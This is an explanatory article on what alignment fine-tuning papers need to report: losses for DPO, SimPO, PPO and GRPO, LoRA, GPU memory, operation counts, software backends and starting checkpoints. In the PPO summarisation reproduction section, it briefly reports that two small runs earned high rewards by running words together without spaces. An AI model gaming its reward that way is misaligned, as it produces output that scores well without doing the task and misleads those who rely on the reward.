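# Reporting compute, hardware and hyperparameters in alignment fine-tuning experiments

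## What it means to reproduce or compare a fine-tuning experiment

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Alignment fine-tuning is meant to change how the model behaves, so that it follows instructions, gives answers that people prefer or declines certain requests. Much of the research compares training methods. A team trains one model with a new method and others with older methods, scores them all on the same benchmarks and reports that the new method scored higher by some number of points.

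That number depends not only on the method but also on the starting model (the backbone), the length at which the software cuts long texts, the number of examples behind each update, the effort spent searching for good settings, and the machines and software. A reader who lacks this information cannot repeat the experiment or tell how much of the winning margin is due to the method. Direct preference optimisation, now a standard method, was published with its formula in May 2023, but Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that people needed until about that autumn to find the data and settings that made it work.

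### The training methods

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A component called the tokeniser does the cutting, and different models cut differently. Given a prompt $x$, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

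Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. No term can be positive, so a longer response usually has a lower total.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses token by token. Training minimizes a loss, and *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (2024) gives the SFT loss for one example as the negative of the sum above, divided by $|y|$.

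Preference learning uses a different kind of data, called preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and one as rejected, by a person or by another model. In the older method, developers first train a reward model to score chosen responses above rejected ones. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Researchers call this online reinforcement learning because the training data come from the model as it changes.

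Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the classic algorithm for that last step. It limits how far a single update can move the model, and the reward usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. PPO is memory-intensive. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reports that it usually keeps three or four models in GPU memory at once. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops one of them, the value network that PPO trains to predict future reward, and instead samples several responses to the same prompt and judges each against the rest of the group.

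Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model can learn from the pairs directly. Let the gain $g_\theta(y)$ of a response be the log-probability that the model in training gives it, less the log-probability that a second, frozen model gives it:

$$g_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

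DPO then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w)-g_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the preference pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. In each pair, $y_w$ is the chosen ("winning") response and $y_l$ is the rejected ("losing") one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy used to measure how far the trained model has moved. The reference is normally the SFT model from which training starts. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive coefficient that scales the preference signal. The loss falls when the trained model raises the log-probability of the chosen response, relative to the reference model, by more than that of the rejected one. At the first step the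 two models are identical, so both increases are zero and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.693$ for every pair, whatever the value of $\beta$. Anyone rerunning a DPO experiment can use this value as a check.

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced as a simpler alternative, removes the reference model. In place of the gain it uses $a_\theta(y)$, the average log-probability per token of the response:

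$$a_\theta(y)=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,a_\theta(y_w)-a_\theta(y_l)\,]-\gamma\big)\Big]$$

As before, $|y|$ is the length of the response in tokens. The new symbol $\gamma$ (gamma) is a target margin, the amount by which the chosen response should beat the rejected one. The other symbols have the same meaning as in DPO.

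Any of these methods can update all the weights of a model or only a few. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA at rank 16 trains two thin matrices with about 131,000 numbers in total, less than one per cent as many. The choice also affects the learning rate. The *DPO Trainer* page for TRL, Hugging Face's widely used open-source training library, advises a rate of about $10^{-5}$ for LoRA adapters, higher than for full fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues had used $10^{-6}$ by default.

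### Sums and averages

DPO sums log-probabilities over the tokens of a response, while SimPO averages them. The difference is easy to miss because the sum is implicit in the term $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ in the DPO formula. Suppose a chosen response has 200 tokens and a rejected one has 100, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01 over the reference model. The model has learned no per-token preference, but the summed log-probability has risen by 2.0 for the chosen response and 1.0 for the rejected one. At a beta of 0.1, the DPO loss for this pair has therefore dropped from 0.693 to 0.644. If the loss used averages, the two gains would cancel and it would stay at 0.693.

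A paper that calls standard DPO length-normalised either misdescribes the loss or used a variant without saying so. The terms are easy to confuse. Hugging Face describes the default DPO loss as working on the "normalized likelihood", meaning the likelihood divided by that of the reference model, and lists a separate option, `sigmoid_norm`, that divides by the number of tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) correctly says that length normalisation is built into SimPO but needs explicit handling in DPO.

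The reference model does offset length to some degree. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the length of a response and the average log-probability that the trained model gives it. They found 0.34 for SimPO, 0.59 for DPO and 0.82 for SimPO without its division by length (the factor $1/|y|$). They also tested the methods on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 questions with those of a baseline. Among the methods trained from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model, SimPO had the highest length-controlled win rate, at 21.5 per cent, and DPO had 15.1. Without the division, SimPO fell to 11.9.

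Beta means different things in DPO and SimPO, so running both at the same value does not make their settings comparable. In DPO, beta multiplies a difference between two totals over all tokens, which can run into the tens. In SimPO, it multiplies a difference between per-token averages. In their search for good values, Meng and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO but 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO.

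### Four aims

People use the word "reproduce" for several undertakings, and each needs different information.

The narrowest kind of reproduction is the exact rerun, in which someone runs the original code on the original data and expects the original number. This depends almost entirely on having the code, software versions, configuration files and seed (the number that initialises random choices), and hardly requires an explanation of the method. An independent reproduction uses new code, perhaps with another backbone, to test whether the same finding appears. The explanation matters more here because the new team must know which choices the finding is supposed to depend on. A fair comparison tests whether one method beats another, so the reader has to know what the methods shared and how hard the researchers looked for good settings for each. Someone planning a project may only want a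 cost estimate, which depends mainly on the GPU model, the number of GPUs and the hours of use, including failed and exploratory runs.

A report can serve one of these purposes very well and still be inadequate for another. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared eight algorithms on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Li released the code, configurations and raw evaluation outputs, and reported a total of about 235 hours on H100 GPUs, or roughly \$705. This gives readers a good basis for rerunning the study or budgeting for a similar one.

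Li compared SimPO with DPO using a beta of 0.1 for both and a gamma of 0.5 for SimPO. In the SimPO loss, the chosen response reaches its target margin when its average log-probability exceeds that of the rejected response by $\gamma/\beta$. With Li's values that is 5, so the tokens of the chosen response must be, on geometric average, about 150 times as probable as those of the rejected one. The four settings that Meng and colleagues published give a $\gamma/\beta$ between 0.12 and 0.8, which requires the chosen tokens to be at most a little over twice as probable. With Li's values, practically no pair reaches the target, and the loss keeps pushing all pairs apart with nearly the same weight.

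On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, SimPO scored 38.7 per cent against 49.1 for DPO at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, with the same beta and gamma, SimPO ranked first. The unusual setting therefore does not always make SimPO perform badly, but these runs do not show whether the method or its beta caused the low score at the smaller size. Rerunning the released code would not settle this, because it would only produce the same 38.7.

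### How much a reproduction of PPO summarisation had to recover

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with PPO to summarise Reddit posts and found that people preferred the larger models' summaries more often. Four years later, Huang and colleagues set out to reproduce this result, one of the founding results of the field, with openly available models and new code. They listed 25 details they had to settle along the way.

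They recovered some of these details by comparing OpenAI's code with the paper. The paper gave the spread of the random starting weights in the reward model's output layer as $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the width of the model, but the code used $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. If both are standard deviations, they differ by a factor of about 45 when $d$ is 2,048. OpenAI's preprocessing also cut posts longer than 512 tokens at a paragraph break, whereas most software would cut them mid-sentence.

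Huang and colleagues had to guess other details. The original PPO run covered a million episodes, but the dataset held only 116,722 training posts, so they inferred that OpenAI had reshuffled the posts and gone through them about eight and a half times. They also noticed that the original model's summaries always stopped within 48 tokens. They suspected that OpenAI had given a fixed score of −1 to any summary without an end-of-text token, as earlier OpenAI code did, and they adopted that rule.

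Seemingly minor details also mattered. Many programmers use the end-of-text token as padding to bring short examples up to a common length. Training ignores padding, so the model never learns to produce the end token and tends to keep writing when it should stop. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, makes the log-probabilities differ from one pass to the next. This interferes with both PPO's limit on updates and the drift penalty, so Huang and colleagues turned it off. They also had to adjust the 48-token limit, because the same reference summaries came to as many as 53 tokens under the tokeniser of Pythia, the model family they used.

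Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's finding but not its numbers. Summaries improved with model size across 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and a GPT-3.5 judge preferred those of the best 6.9-billion model to the human-written references nearly 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI had searched for a learning rate separately at each stage, whereas Huang and colleagues used a single one throughout, with four seeds per size. They also reported the failures: two of the 1-billion runs earned high rewards by running words together without spaces, and the judge preferred their summaries less than 20 per cent of the time. This independent reproduction is strong evidence, arguably stronger than an exact rerun, because the result held with a different model family, code and learning rate. Hugging Face's earlier *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) aimed closer to a rerun, taking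 OpenAI's 2019 code and trying to match its learning curves.

The problem has persisted since PPO stopped being the dominant method. The example GRPO configuration in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* includes a comment that the paper introducing the method "doesn't specify its hyperparameters", so it uses values from the later DeepSeek-R1 paper instead.

### Four groups of settings

A hyperparameter is a setting, such as the learning rate, that is chosen by the researcher rather than learned in training. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, part of a guide to tuning, divides hyperparameters into scientific ones, whose effect the experiment is meant to measure, nuisance ones, which must be optimised for the comparison to be meaningful, and fixed ones. The *Lecture 11 Cheat Sheet*, notes from a university course on that guide, concludes from this that the tuning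 procedure is part of the algorithm in any empirical comparison.

It helps to sort the settings in a fine-tuning paper into four groups. Some settings, such as SimPO's division by length, define the method, so changing them makes it a different method. Researchers keep a second group the same across all methods and tune a third separately for each method. They consider the rest, such as the padding token, incidental and mention them in a footnote or not at all.

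In the SimPO paper, Meng and colleagues trained every preference method for one epoch (a single pass through the data), with a batch size of 128 and a limit of 2,048 tokens. They searched the learning rate and the method's own coefficients, such as beta, separately for each method. They disclose in a footnote that KTO, a competing method, originally used the RMSprop optimiser, while here every method used Adam. DPO's default was also RMSprop, which the footnote does not mention. In another footnote, they explain that for one backbone they chose the sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated answers are, by trying five values with DPO and using the best one for every method. That probably favours DPO slightly, so it does not undermine the claim that SimPO won, but readers can only work this out because of the footnote.

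Nothing about a setting assigns it permanently to one group. Three of the studies above treated the same four settings as follows.

| Setting | Meng and colleagues | Li | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit | 2,048 tokens for all methods | 512 tokens for mathematics, 1,024 for code | 512 tokens for the post, 53 for a generated summary |
| Learning rate | searched for each method | $10^{-6}$ for all methods | $3\times10^{-6}$ at every stage |
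| Beta | searched for each method | 0.1 for all preference methods | 0.05 for both PPO and DPO |
| Optimiser | Adam for all methods | AdamW for all methods | AdamW at every stage |

The role of sequence length varies most between experiments. Meng and colleagues apply the same maximum length to every method they compare. In the summarisation work, the limit on generated text is part of the method, because a summary that has not ended by token 53 gets a reward of −1 whatever its quality. If the limit were raised to 100, the same model would receive different rewards for the same behaviour. Rafailov and colleagues list their default beta, batch size, optimiser, learning rate and warm-up in one paragraph but give no length there, as one might with a setting considered incidental. In the GRPO configuration that Hugging Face borrowed from DeepSeek-R1, the limit is 32,768 tokens per response, which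 determines how long a model can reason before it has to answer. Someone comparing GRPO with a method that learns from short written solutions would have good reason to tune the limit separately for each.

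## GPU memory, training time and total compute

Allowing responses of up to 32,768 tokens, as in that GRPO configuration, requires hardware that can hold and process texts of that length. Hardware also constrains many other settings and determines what an experiment costs. Papers describe these constraints and costs with five measures.

The *GPU memory class* is the memory of one accelerator, commonly 24, 40 or 80 GB, and it limits which runs fit on it. *Peak memory* is the most that a run occupied at any moment, so someone with a smaller card can use it to judge whether the same run would fit. *Wall-clock time* is the time from the start of a run to its finish. *GPU-hours* are the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours of use, so eight GPUs for half an hour and one GPU for four hours both come to four GPU-hours. They indicate what a run cost only if the reader knows the GPU model, because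 some GPUs do several times as much work in an hour as others. *Floating-point operations* are the additions and multiplications that training requires. Their number depends on the model being trained, the method and the data, and hardly at all on the hardware.

The statement "We trained on eight A100s" does not fully specify GPU memory, training time or total compute. Nvidia sold the A100 with either 40 GB or 80 GB of memory, and the statement omits how many hours the training took.

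### What fills the memory

Take a model with 8 billion parameters and full fine-tuning with AdamW, the usual optimiser. In mixed precision, the software does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers and keeps a more exact 32-bit copy of the weights for the updates. AdamW also keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient (which shows how the loss responds to a change in that weight) and one of the squared gradient. Each parameter then needs

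$$\underbrace{2}_{\text{16-bit weight}}+\underbrace{2}_{\text{gradient}}+\underbrace{4}_{\text{32-bit copy}}+\underbrace{4+4}_{\text{AdamW averages}}=16\ \text{bytes}$$

At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 128 GB. *LoRAFusion* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule to get 1,120 GB for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. DPO's frozen reference model needs only its weights, at 2 bytes each, so for the 8-billion-parameter model it adds 16 GB and brings the total to 144 GB. If the user names a model without choosing a precision, Hugging Face's DPO trainer loads it in 32 bits, and a reference copy at that precision would take 32 GB.

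LoRA removes most of the 128 GB, because the frozen weights take 16 GB and only the adapters need gradients and optimiser state. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports 0.70 billion adapter parameters for Llama-3.1-8B at rank 256. At rank 16 there would be about 44 million, which would take 0.7 GB including their gradients and optimiser state. LoRA also needs no second copy of the model as the reference, because switching the adapters off restores the starting model.

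Quantisation stores the frozen weights in fewer bits. At 4 bits, 8 billion weights take 4 GB, plus some overhead for scaling constants and for layers that stay in 16 bits. Rounding changes the weights, so a quantised backbone is a slightly different starting model.

Sharding splits the weights, gradients and optimiser state across several GPUs. The total memory these take up stays the same, but the GPUs have to send each other the pieces they need.

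Precomputing is possible because the reference model never changes. The software runs it over the dataset once, stores the log-probability of every response and unloads it. For 60,000 pairs, this replaces 16 GB of weights with 120,000 numbers, or about half a megabyte. Hugging Face's trainer offers this as an option but leaves it off by default. The option can't be combined with Liger, a set of optimised GPU routines that Hugging Face says cuts memory use by 60 per cent, so users have to choose between them.

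| Setup for an 8-billion-parameter model | Memory per GPU before activations |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no reference model | 128 GB |
| Full DPO, reference model in memory | 144 GB |
| Full DPO, precomputed reference log-probabilities | 128 GB |
| Full DPO, everything sharded over 8 GPUs | 18 GB |
| DPO with LoRA at rank 16, 16-bit weights | about 17 GB |
| DPO with LoRA at rank 16, 4-bit weights | about 5 GB |

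Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass (the computation from input to output) that the backward pass uses to compute the gradients. Activation memory grows with sequence length and with the micro-batch size (the number of examples one GPU processes at once). In LoRA training, activations take up most of the memory, as *FedQuad* (2025) shows in measurements on the language model RoBERTa-large.

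The output layer can take a lot of memory because it produces one score for every vocabulary entry at every position. Two preference pairs at 1,024 tokens per sequence have 4,096 positions. With a vocabulary of 151,000, that means about 620 million scores, or 2.5 GB in 32 bits. Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* describes a loss that processes these scores in chunks and typically lowers peak memory by about 30 per cent. This loss is the default for SFT, so a comparison of peak memory between SFT and DPO in this library may partly reflect the chunked loss.

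Gradient checkpointing stores only some of the activations and recomputes the others during the backward pass. This saves memory but requires more computation. Hugging Face's trainers enable it by default.

### How memory class shapes an experiment

On a 24 GB card, the 16-bit LoRA setup leaves about 7 GB for activations. To fit within that, the researcher can reduce the micro-batch, shorten the length limit, quantise the weights or turn on checkpointing. A smaller micro-batch does little harm because the effective batch size can be restored with gradient accumulation, which adds up gradients over several micro-batches before each update. A shorter length limit cuts off parts of the training text, so the model never trains on them.

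*Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025) reports such a case on an 8 GB RTX 3070 Ti. LoRA runs at ranks 16, 96 and 256 fit in memory with a batch size of 8 and no checkpointing, and took between 59 and 73 minutes. Rank 896 fit only with a batch size of 2, gradient accumulation over four steps and checkpointing. It took almost as long as full fine-tuning (384 minutes), although it updated fewer weights. The effective batch size was 8 in all the LoRA runs, but the longer time at rank 896 was partly due to the card's limited memory rather than the higher rank. According to the paper, checkpointing doubles the computing time, but the extra forward pass should add only about half in LoRA training, as the count below shows.

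Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA to save memory does not necessarily lower quality. Thinking Machines Lab compared the two on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with a separate learning-rate search for every condition. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics it did so even at rank 1. The best learning rate was about ten times higher for LoRA, so a team that switches without raising its rate will probably get poor results. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and LoRA performed worse when applied only to the attention layers. None of these runs used DPO, so applying the result to preference pairs is an assumption, though a plausible one.

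### Counting operations

In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. The backward pass does two matrix products of the same size, one for the gradient of the layer's inputs and one for the gradient of its weights, which adds four operations per weight. The usual estimate is therefore six operations per parameter per token. It leaves out part of the attention computation, which matters little for sequences of 500 tokens but much more for sequences of 32,000.

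Suppose a dataset has 60,000 preference pairs and each sequence, prompt and response together, has 500 tokens. Two sequences per pair make 60 million tokens. One epoch of a reference-free method such as SimPO then needs

$$6\times(8\times10^{9})\times(6\times10^{7})\approx 2.9\times10^{18}$$

operations. DPO also runs the reference model forward over every token, at two operations per parameter:

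$$(6+2)\times(8\times10^{9})\times(6\times10^{7})\approx 3.8\times10^{18}$$

At a sustained 400 trillion operations per second, roughly 40 per cent of an H100's peak, these runs take 2.0 and 2.7 GPU-hours. An A100's peak is 312 trillion operations per second, according to *Chronicals* (2026), a paper on a fine-tuning framework. At 40 per cent of that peak, the same runs would take 6.4 and 8.5 GPU-hours.

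Both methods were trained on the same 60,000 pairs, but DPO used a third more compute. With the same compute as DPO, the reference-free method could have processed 80,000 pairs. SFT on the chosen responses alone would need 1.4e18 operations, less than half of DPO's total, though a paper might also report its dataset as 60,000 examples.

Precomputing the reference log-probabilities saves operations when training lasts more than one epoch, because a reference model kept in memory repeats the same forward passes in each epoch. Hugging Face's DPO trainer runs for three epochs by default. Precomputing saves no operations in a single one-epoch run, because the reference model still has to process every response once. The stored values can also be reused across runs in a search over beta or the learning rate, provided that the data, tokenisation and length limit stay the same.

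Checkpointing adds up to one more forward pass, which raises the operation count from six to as many as eight for the reference-free method and from eight to as many as ten for DPO. A reference-free run with checkpointing can therefore need as many operations as a DPO run without it. If a paper does not report this setting, readers cannot tell whether a difference in compute comes from the loss or from checkpointing.

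Sources disagree on how to count LoRA's compute. The frozen weights need no gradients, which removes one of the three large matrix products and leaves four operations per parameter per token. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines experiments, therefore puts LoRA at about 67 per cent of the compute of full fine-tuning. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) counts about two operations, for one forward pass through the frozen model plus a small amount for the adapters. That is too low in most cases, because the gradient has to pass back through the frozen layers to reach the adapters below them. In the example, a reference-free LoRA run would take 1.9e18 operations by the first rule and 0.96e18 by the second. A paper that applied the second rule to its own method and the first to a competitor's would halve its own reported compute.

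### From operations to hours

Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, timed LoRA and full fine-tuning on an A100 with a batch size of 4. LoRA was slower in all three models tested, even though it needs a third fewer operations. For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 at 512 tokens, one forward and backward pass took 222 milliseconds with LoRA and 177 with full fine-tuning. These times leave out the optimiser's update, which takes longer in full fine-tuning. Updating 1.5 billion weights moves about 40 GB of data, which takes about 20 milliseconds on an A100, so including the update would narrow the gap but not close it.

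The explanation lies in how fast a GPU can move data. An A100 can do 156 operations in the time it takes to load one byte from its main memory, and a computation that does fewer operations per byte leaves the processor waiting. For the thin matrices of LoRA, Zhu and colleagues give the number of operations per byte as

$$I=\frac{1}{\frac{1}{r}+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}}$$

where $r$ is the rank, $n$ the width of the layer's output and $m$ the number of tokens in the batch. At rank 16, a width of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, $I$ is about 16, while an H100 needs around 295 to stay busy. These multiplications can thus use about 5 per cent of the chip's peak speed. In their measurements, adding LoRA to a frozen layer slowed its forward pass by about 40 per cent and its backward pass by 36, and memory traffic rose 2.64-fold. Ranks 16 and 32 took nearly the same time, as one would expect if data movement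 is the bottleneck.

LoRA can also be faster. *FedQuad* reports that LoRA cut the time per batch for RoBERTa-large on an A6000 from 1,002 to 699 milliseconds. This 30 per cent saving is close to the one-third expected from the operation count. The model, the GPU and the software differ from Ko's, and any of them could explain the disagreement, so a claim about speed needs a measurement on a named machine.

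Padding is another reason operation counts and times diverge. Software usually pads the sequences in a batch to the length of the longest one. Four sequences of 200, 300, 400 and 1,100 tokens average 500, but the padded batch has 4,400 positions for 2,000 real tokens. An estimate based on the average would miss more than half the work. Packing several texts into one row avoids much of this waste, as does joining a batch into one long sequence without padding.

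When training runs on several GPUs, those that receive short texts also have to wait for those that receive long ones. Zhu and colleagues found that uneven text lengths slowed LoRA training of a 70-billion-parameter model on four H100s by up to about 30 per cent. In the same setup, but with texts of equal length, raising the batch size from 4 to 32 examples increased throughput by 84 per cent under one form of sharding, although the number of operations per example stayed the same.

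Wall-clock time usually includes time spent loading data, saving checkpoints and evaluating the model, when no training happens. If a team generates test answers every 100 steps for one method and only at the end for another, the evaluation schedule alone will create a difference in the recorded hours.

### The cost of generating responses

For online methods, the compute count has to include generation. If a GRPO run samples four responses to each of 60,000 prompts, and each prompt-response pair again has 500 tokens, the pairs contain 120 million tokens in total. Training on them takes 5.8e18 operations, and a reference pass and generation take about 1.9e18 each. The total is 9.6e18 operations, two and a half times that of DPO on the same prompts, and a neural reward model would add to it.

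Training time can grow much faster than the number of operations. A model generates a response one token at a time, and at each step the GPU has to read all 16 GB of weights, which takes an H100 at least 4.8 milliseconds. One read serves all the responses being generated at once. If 300 of the 500 tokens are response, the run has to generate 72 million tokens. Reading the weights then takes at least 12 hours with eight responses at a time and at least 1.5 hours with 64, although the number of operations is the same. The number of responses that fit depends on free memory, so the GPU's memory class directly affects speed here.

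Hugging Face's memory guide lists further trade-offs. Its trainers can move the generation software's weights and cache to ordinary computer memory while the model trains, which frees GPU memory but adds some transfer time. They can also avoid gathering a sharded model on one GPU for generation, which prevents memory errors but may slow generation. A report of an online experiment therefore has to include the generation software and its settings as well as the training settings.

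### The same method on two software backends

Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) built AlignTune, a toolkit that runs the same training configuration on either of two backends, TRL or Unsloth. Unsloth is a library of faster, memory-saving routines that replaces parts of Hugging Face's Transformers library throughout a program, which can affect a TRL run in the same environment. Two runs with identical configurations may then train differently because they imported libraries in a different order. AlignTune blocks these replacements when the user selects TRL.

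Lyngkhoi and colleagues used the toolkit to compare the backends. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on 1,000 school mathematics problems for at most 200 steps, and Phi-2 with DPO for 500 steps. Unsloth ran the GRPO experiment 1.28 times as fast with similar accuracy, and it was also faster in the DPO experiment at similar quality. They conclude that researchers can choose a backend for efficiency without confounding a comparison of algorithms. The evidence does not establish this for final scores. The settings list a single seed for GRPO and a default one for DPO, and similar scores in two short experiments do not rule out a difference of a point or two, which is often the margin between methods.

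Training time, however, does depend on the library. Unsloth's speedup over TRL, a factor of 1.28, is almost as large as the factor of 1.33 that separates DPO from a reference-free method in the operation count. If a team ran DPO on Unsloth and SimPO on TRL, the two could finish at nearly the same time. The paper says that the speedup depends on the GPU and refers to an appendix for hardware specifications, but neither the text nor the settings in the appendix name the GPU, so readers cannot tell which GPUs would give the 1.28 speedup.

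### Preference learning on a single consumer GPU

*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) gives the hardware in its title. The method, COALA, freezes the language model and feeds its last-layer activations to a small two-layer network that learns to tell chosen from rejected responses. Training this network is a convex problem, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in an inferior local solution. During generation, the network scores candidate tokens and shifts the probabilities towards the higher-scoring ones.

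COALA trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on one RTX 4090 with 24 GB of memory. For Llama-3.1-8B, the operation counts in the paper come to 17.6 per cent of DPO's. When that model was trained on the team's own educational dataset, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 40.9 per cent with COALA and 40.7 per cent with DPO. When it was trained on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, the rates were 20.6 and 18.9 per cent.

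It is plausible that an 8-billion-parameter model fits on the card, since the frozen weights take 16 GB and no gradients pass through them. The comparison with DPO is much weaker. The competing methods ran on a 40 GB A100 in PyTorch with LoRA, while COALA ran on a different GPU in JAX, so differences in elapsed time cannot be attributed to the method.

Feng and Pilanci say that DPO's reference model would exceed their single GPU's memory, but DPO with LoRA does not need a second copy of the model. By the estimates above, it takes about 17 GB before activations, or about 5 GB with 4-bit weights, so it would probably fit on the 4090 at a modest sequence length. A DPO run with LoRA would have tested the paper's main practical claim.

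The paper does not explain how it obtained its operation counts, and they do not match the usual estimate for a full epoch. It gives DPO on Llama-3.1-8B a total of 10,253 trillion operations for a dataset with 59,045 training pairs. At four operations per parameter per token, that total would cover about five tokens per pair. The DPO count also rises only 19-fold from an 82-million-parameter model to one nearly a hundred times larger. The count for ORPO is a fifth higher than for DPO, although it should be lower because ORPO does not use a reference model.

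That rule still favours COALA. Extracting the activations takes one forward pass, or two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for DPO with LoRA and a reference pass. The saving would therefore be around two thirds, before counting the compute for the small network. Generation offsets some of this saving because the system scores a pool of candidates every five tokens. With five candidates, this roughly doubles the computation per generated token. In the example with 60 million training tokens, the saving would be gone after about 400,000 responses of 300 tokens each. This hardly matters for a small private deployment, but a busy public service could generate that many responses within days.

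The quality comparison also has a weakness, because the published configuration lists a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$ for all the competing methods, twenty times the rate Hugging Face suggests for DPO with LoRA.

### What to hold equal

Researchers who compare two methods have to decide what both should receive the same amount of.

| Held equal | Question it answers | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
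| Examples | Which method gets more out of a given dataset? | a pair has two responses, an SFT example one |
| Tokens | Which gets more out of a given amount of text? | reference passes and generation |
| Updates | Which improves faster per step? | larger batches get more data |
| Operations | Which needs less arithmetic? | memory limits and idle hardware |
| GPU-hours | Which gives the better model on this machine with this software? | differences in how well the code is optimised |
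| Money | Which should a team with a fixed budget use? | prices change |

Training on equal numbers of examples is usually the right way to test whether one preference loss is better than another, because good preference data are scarce and both methods train on the same pairs. Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO in this way. By the count above, DPO used a third more operations, so extra compute cannot explain SimPO's higher score. To equalise operations, they would have had to give SimPO a third more pairs or, if there were none, part of a second epoch. With a second epoch, the experiment would also have tested how well the methods tolerate repeated data.

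Matching the number of examples is a poor way to compare online and offline methods. With the same prompts, the GRPO run in the example uses two and a half times the operations of DPO and also trains on fresh responses. If GRPO performs better, DPO might still have matched it with the same compute, used for more pairs or for new responses sampled from the model. Only a comparison at equal operations or equal GPU-hours can test this. GPU-hours are the better measure here because operation counts greatly understate the time generation takes, but both methods must then run on the same GPU model with software of similar quality.

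Comparing runs at an equal number of updates makes sense for studying the optimisation itself, for example whether a method becomes unstable after a certain number of steps. It is misleading as a comparison of compute, since an update on 128 pairs takes twice as much compute as an update on 64.

A dollar figure includes expenses that the other measures leave out, such as fees for a commercial model that labels pairs or judges answers. At the $3 or so per H100-hour that Li's totals imply, DPO's reference pass in the 60,000-pair example costs about $2. For one run of that size, comparing methods at equal numbers of examples or at equal numbers of operations makes almost no difference to the cost. In a search over thirty settings, the reference passes cost about $60 and the full DPO runs about $240, so the number of trials usually affects the budget far more than the choice of loss does.

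## Starting model, reference model, tokeniser and chat template

Two runs that use the same data, hardware and number of operations can still produce very different results if they start from different weights. A paper therefore has to identify the exact starting model. It also has to identify the tokeniser and chat template files used to turn conversations into tokens, because these can differ even between models of one family.

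### One name, several models

Developers usually release a *base model*, which has only learned to continue text, and an *instruction-tuned* model, which has also gone through SFT and often preference learning and reinforcement learning. A checkpoint is the set of weights saved at any point in this training. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and published separate checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.4 per cent after SFT, 49.8 after DPO and 51.4 at the end. A reported ten-point improvement on "Tülu 3 405B" would therefore be weak if the new method started from the SFT checkpoint, since DPO added 19.4 points there, but impressive if it started from the final model.

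Some developers keep all stages of a model in one repository. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used four stages of K2-Horizon-7B, identified only by their revision names. A reader who loads the model without specifying a revision will get the finished model. A revision name can also point to different files after an update, so it is safer to report the commit hash, which identifies one exact version.

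A finished instruction-tuned model is a questionable starting point. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) used only models that had gone through SFT but not reinforcement learning or preference learning. They argue that developers carefully balance a finished model's performance across many benchmarks, so a higher AlpacaEval score after further training on a narrow chat dataset does not show where the model has become worse.

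### How the starting checkpoint changes the gain

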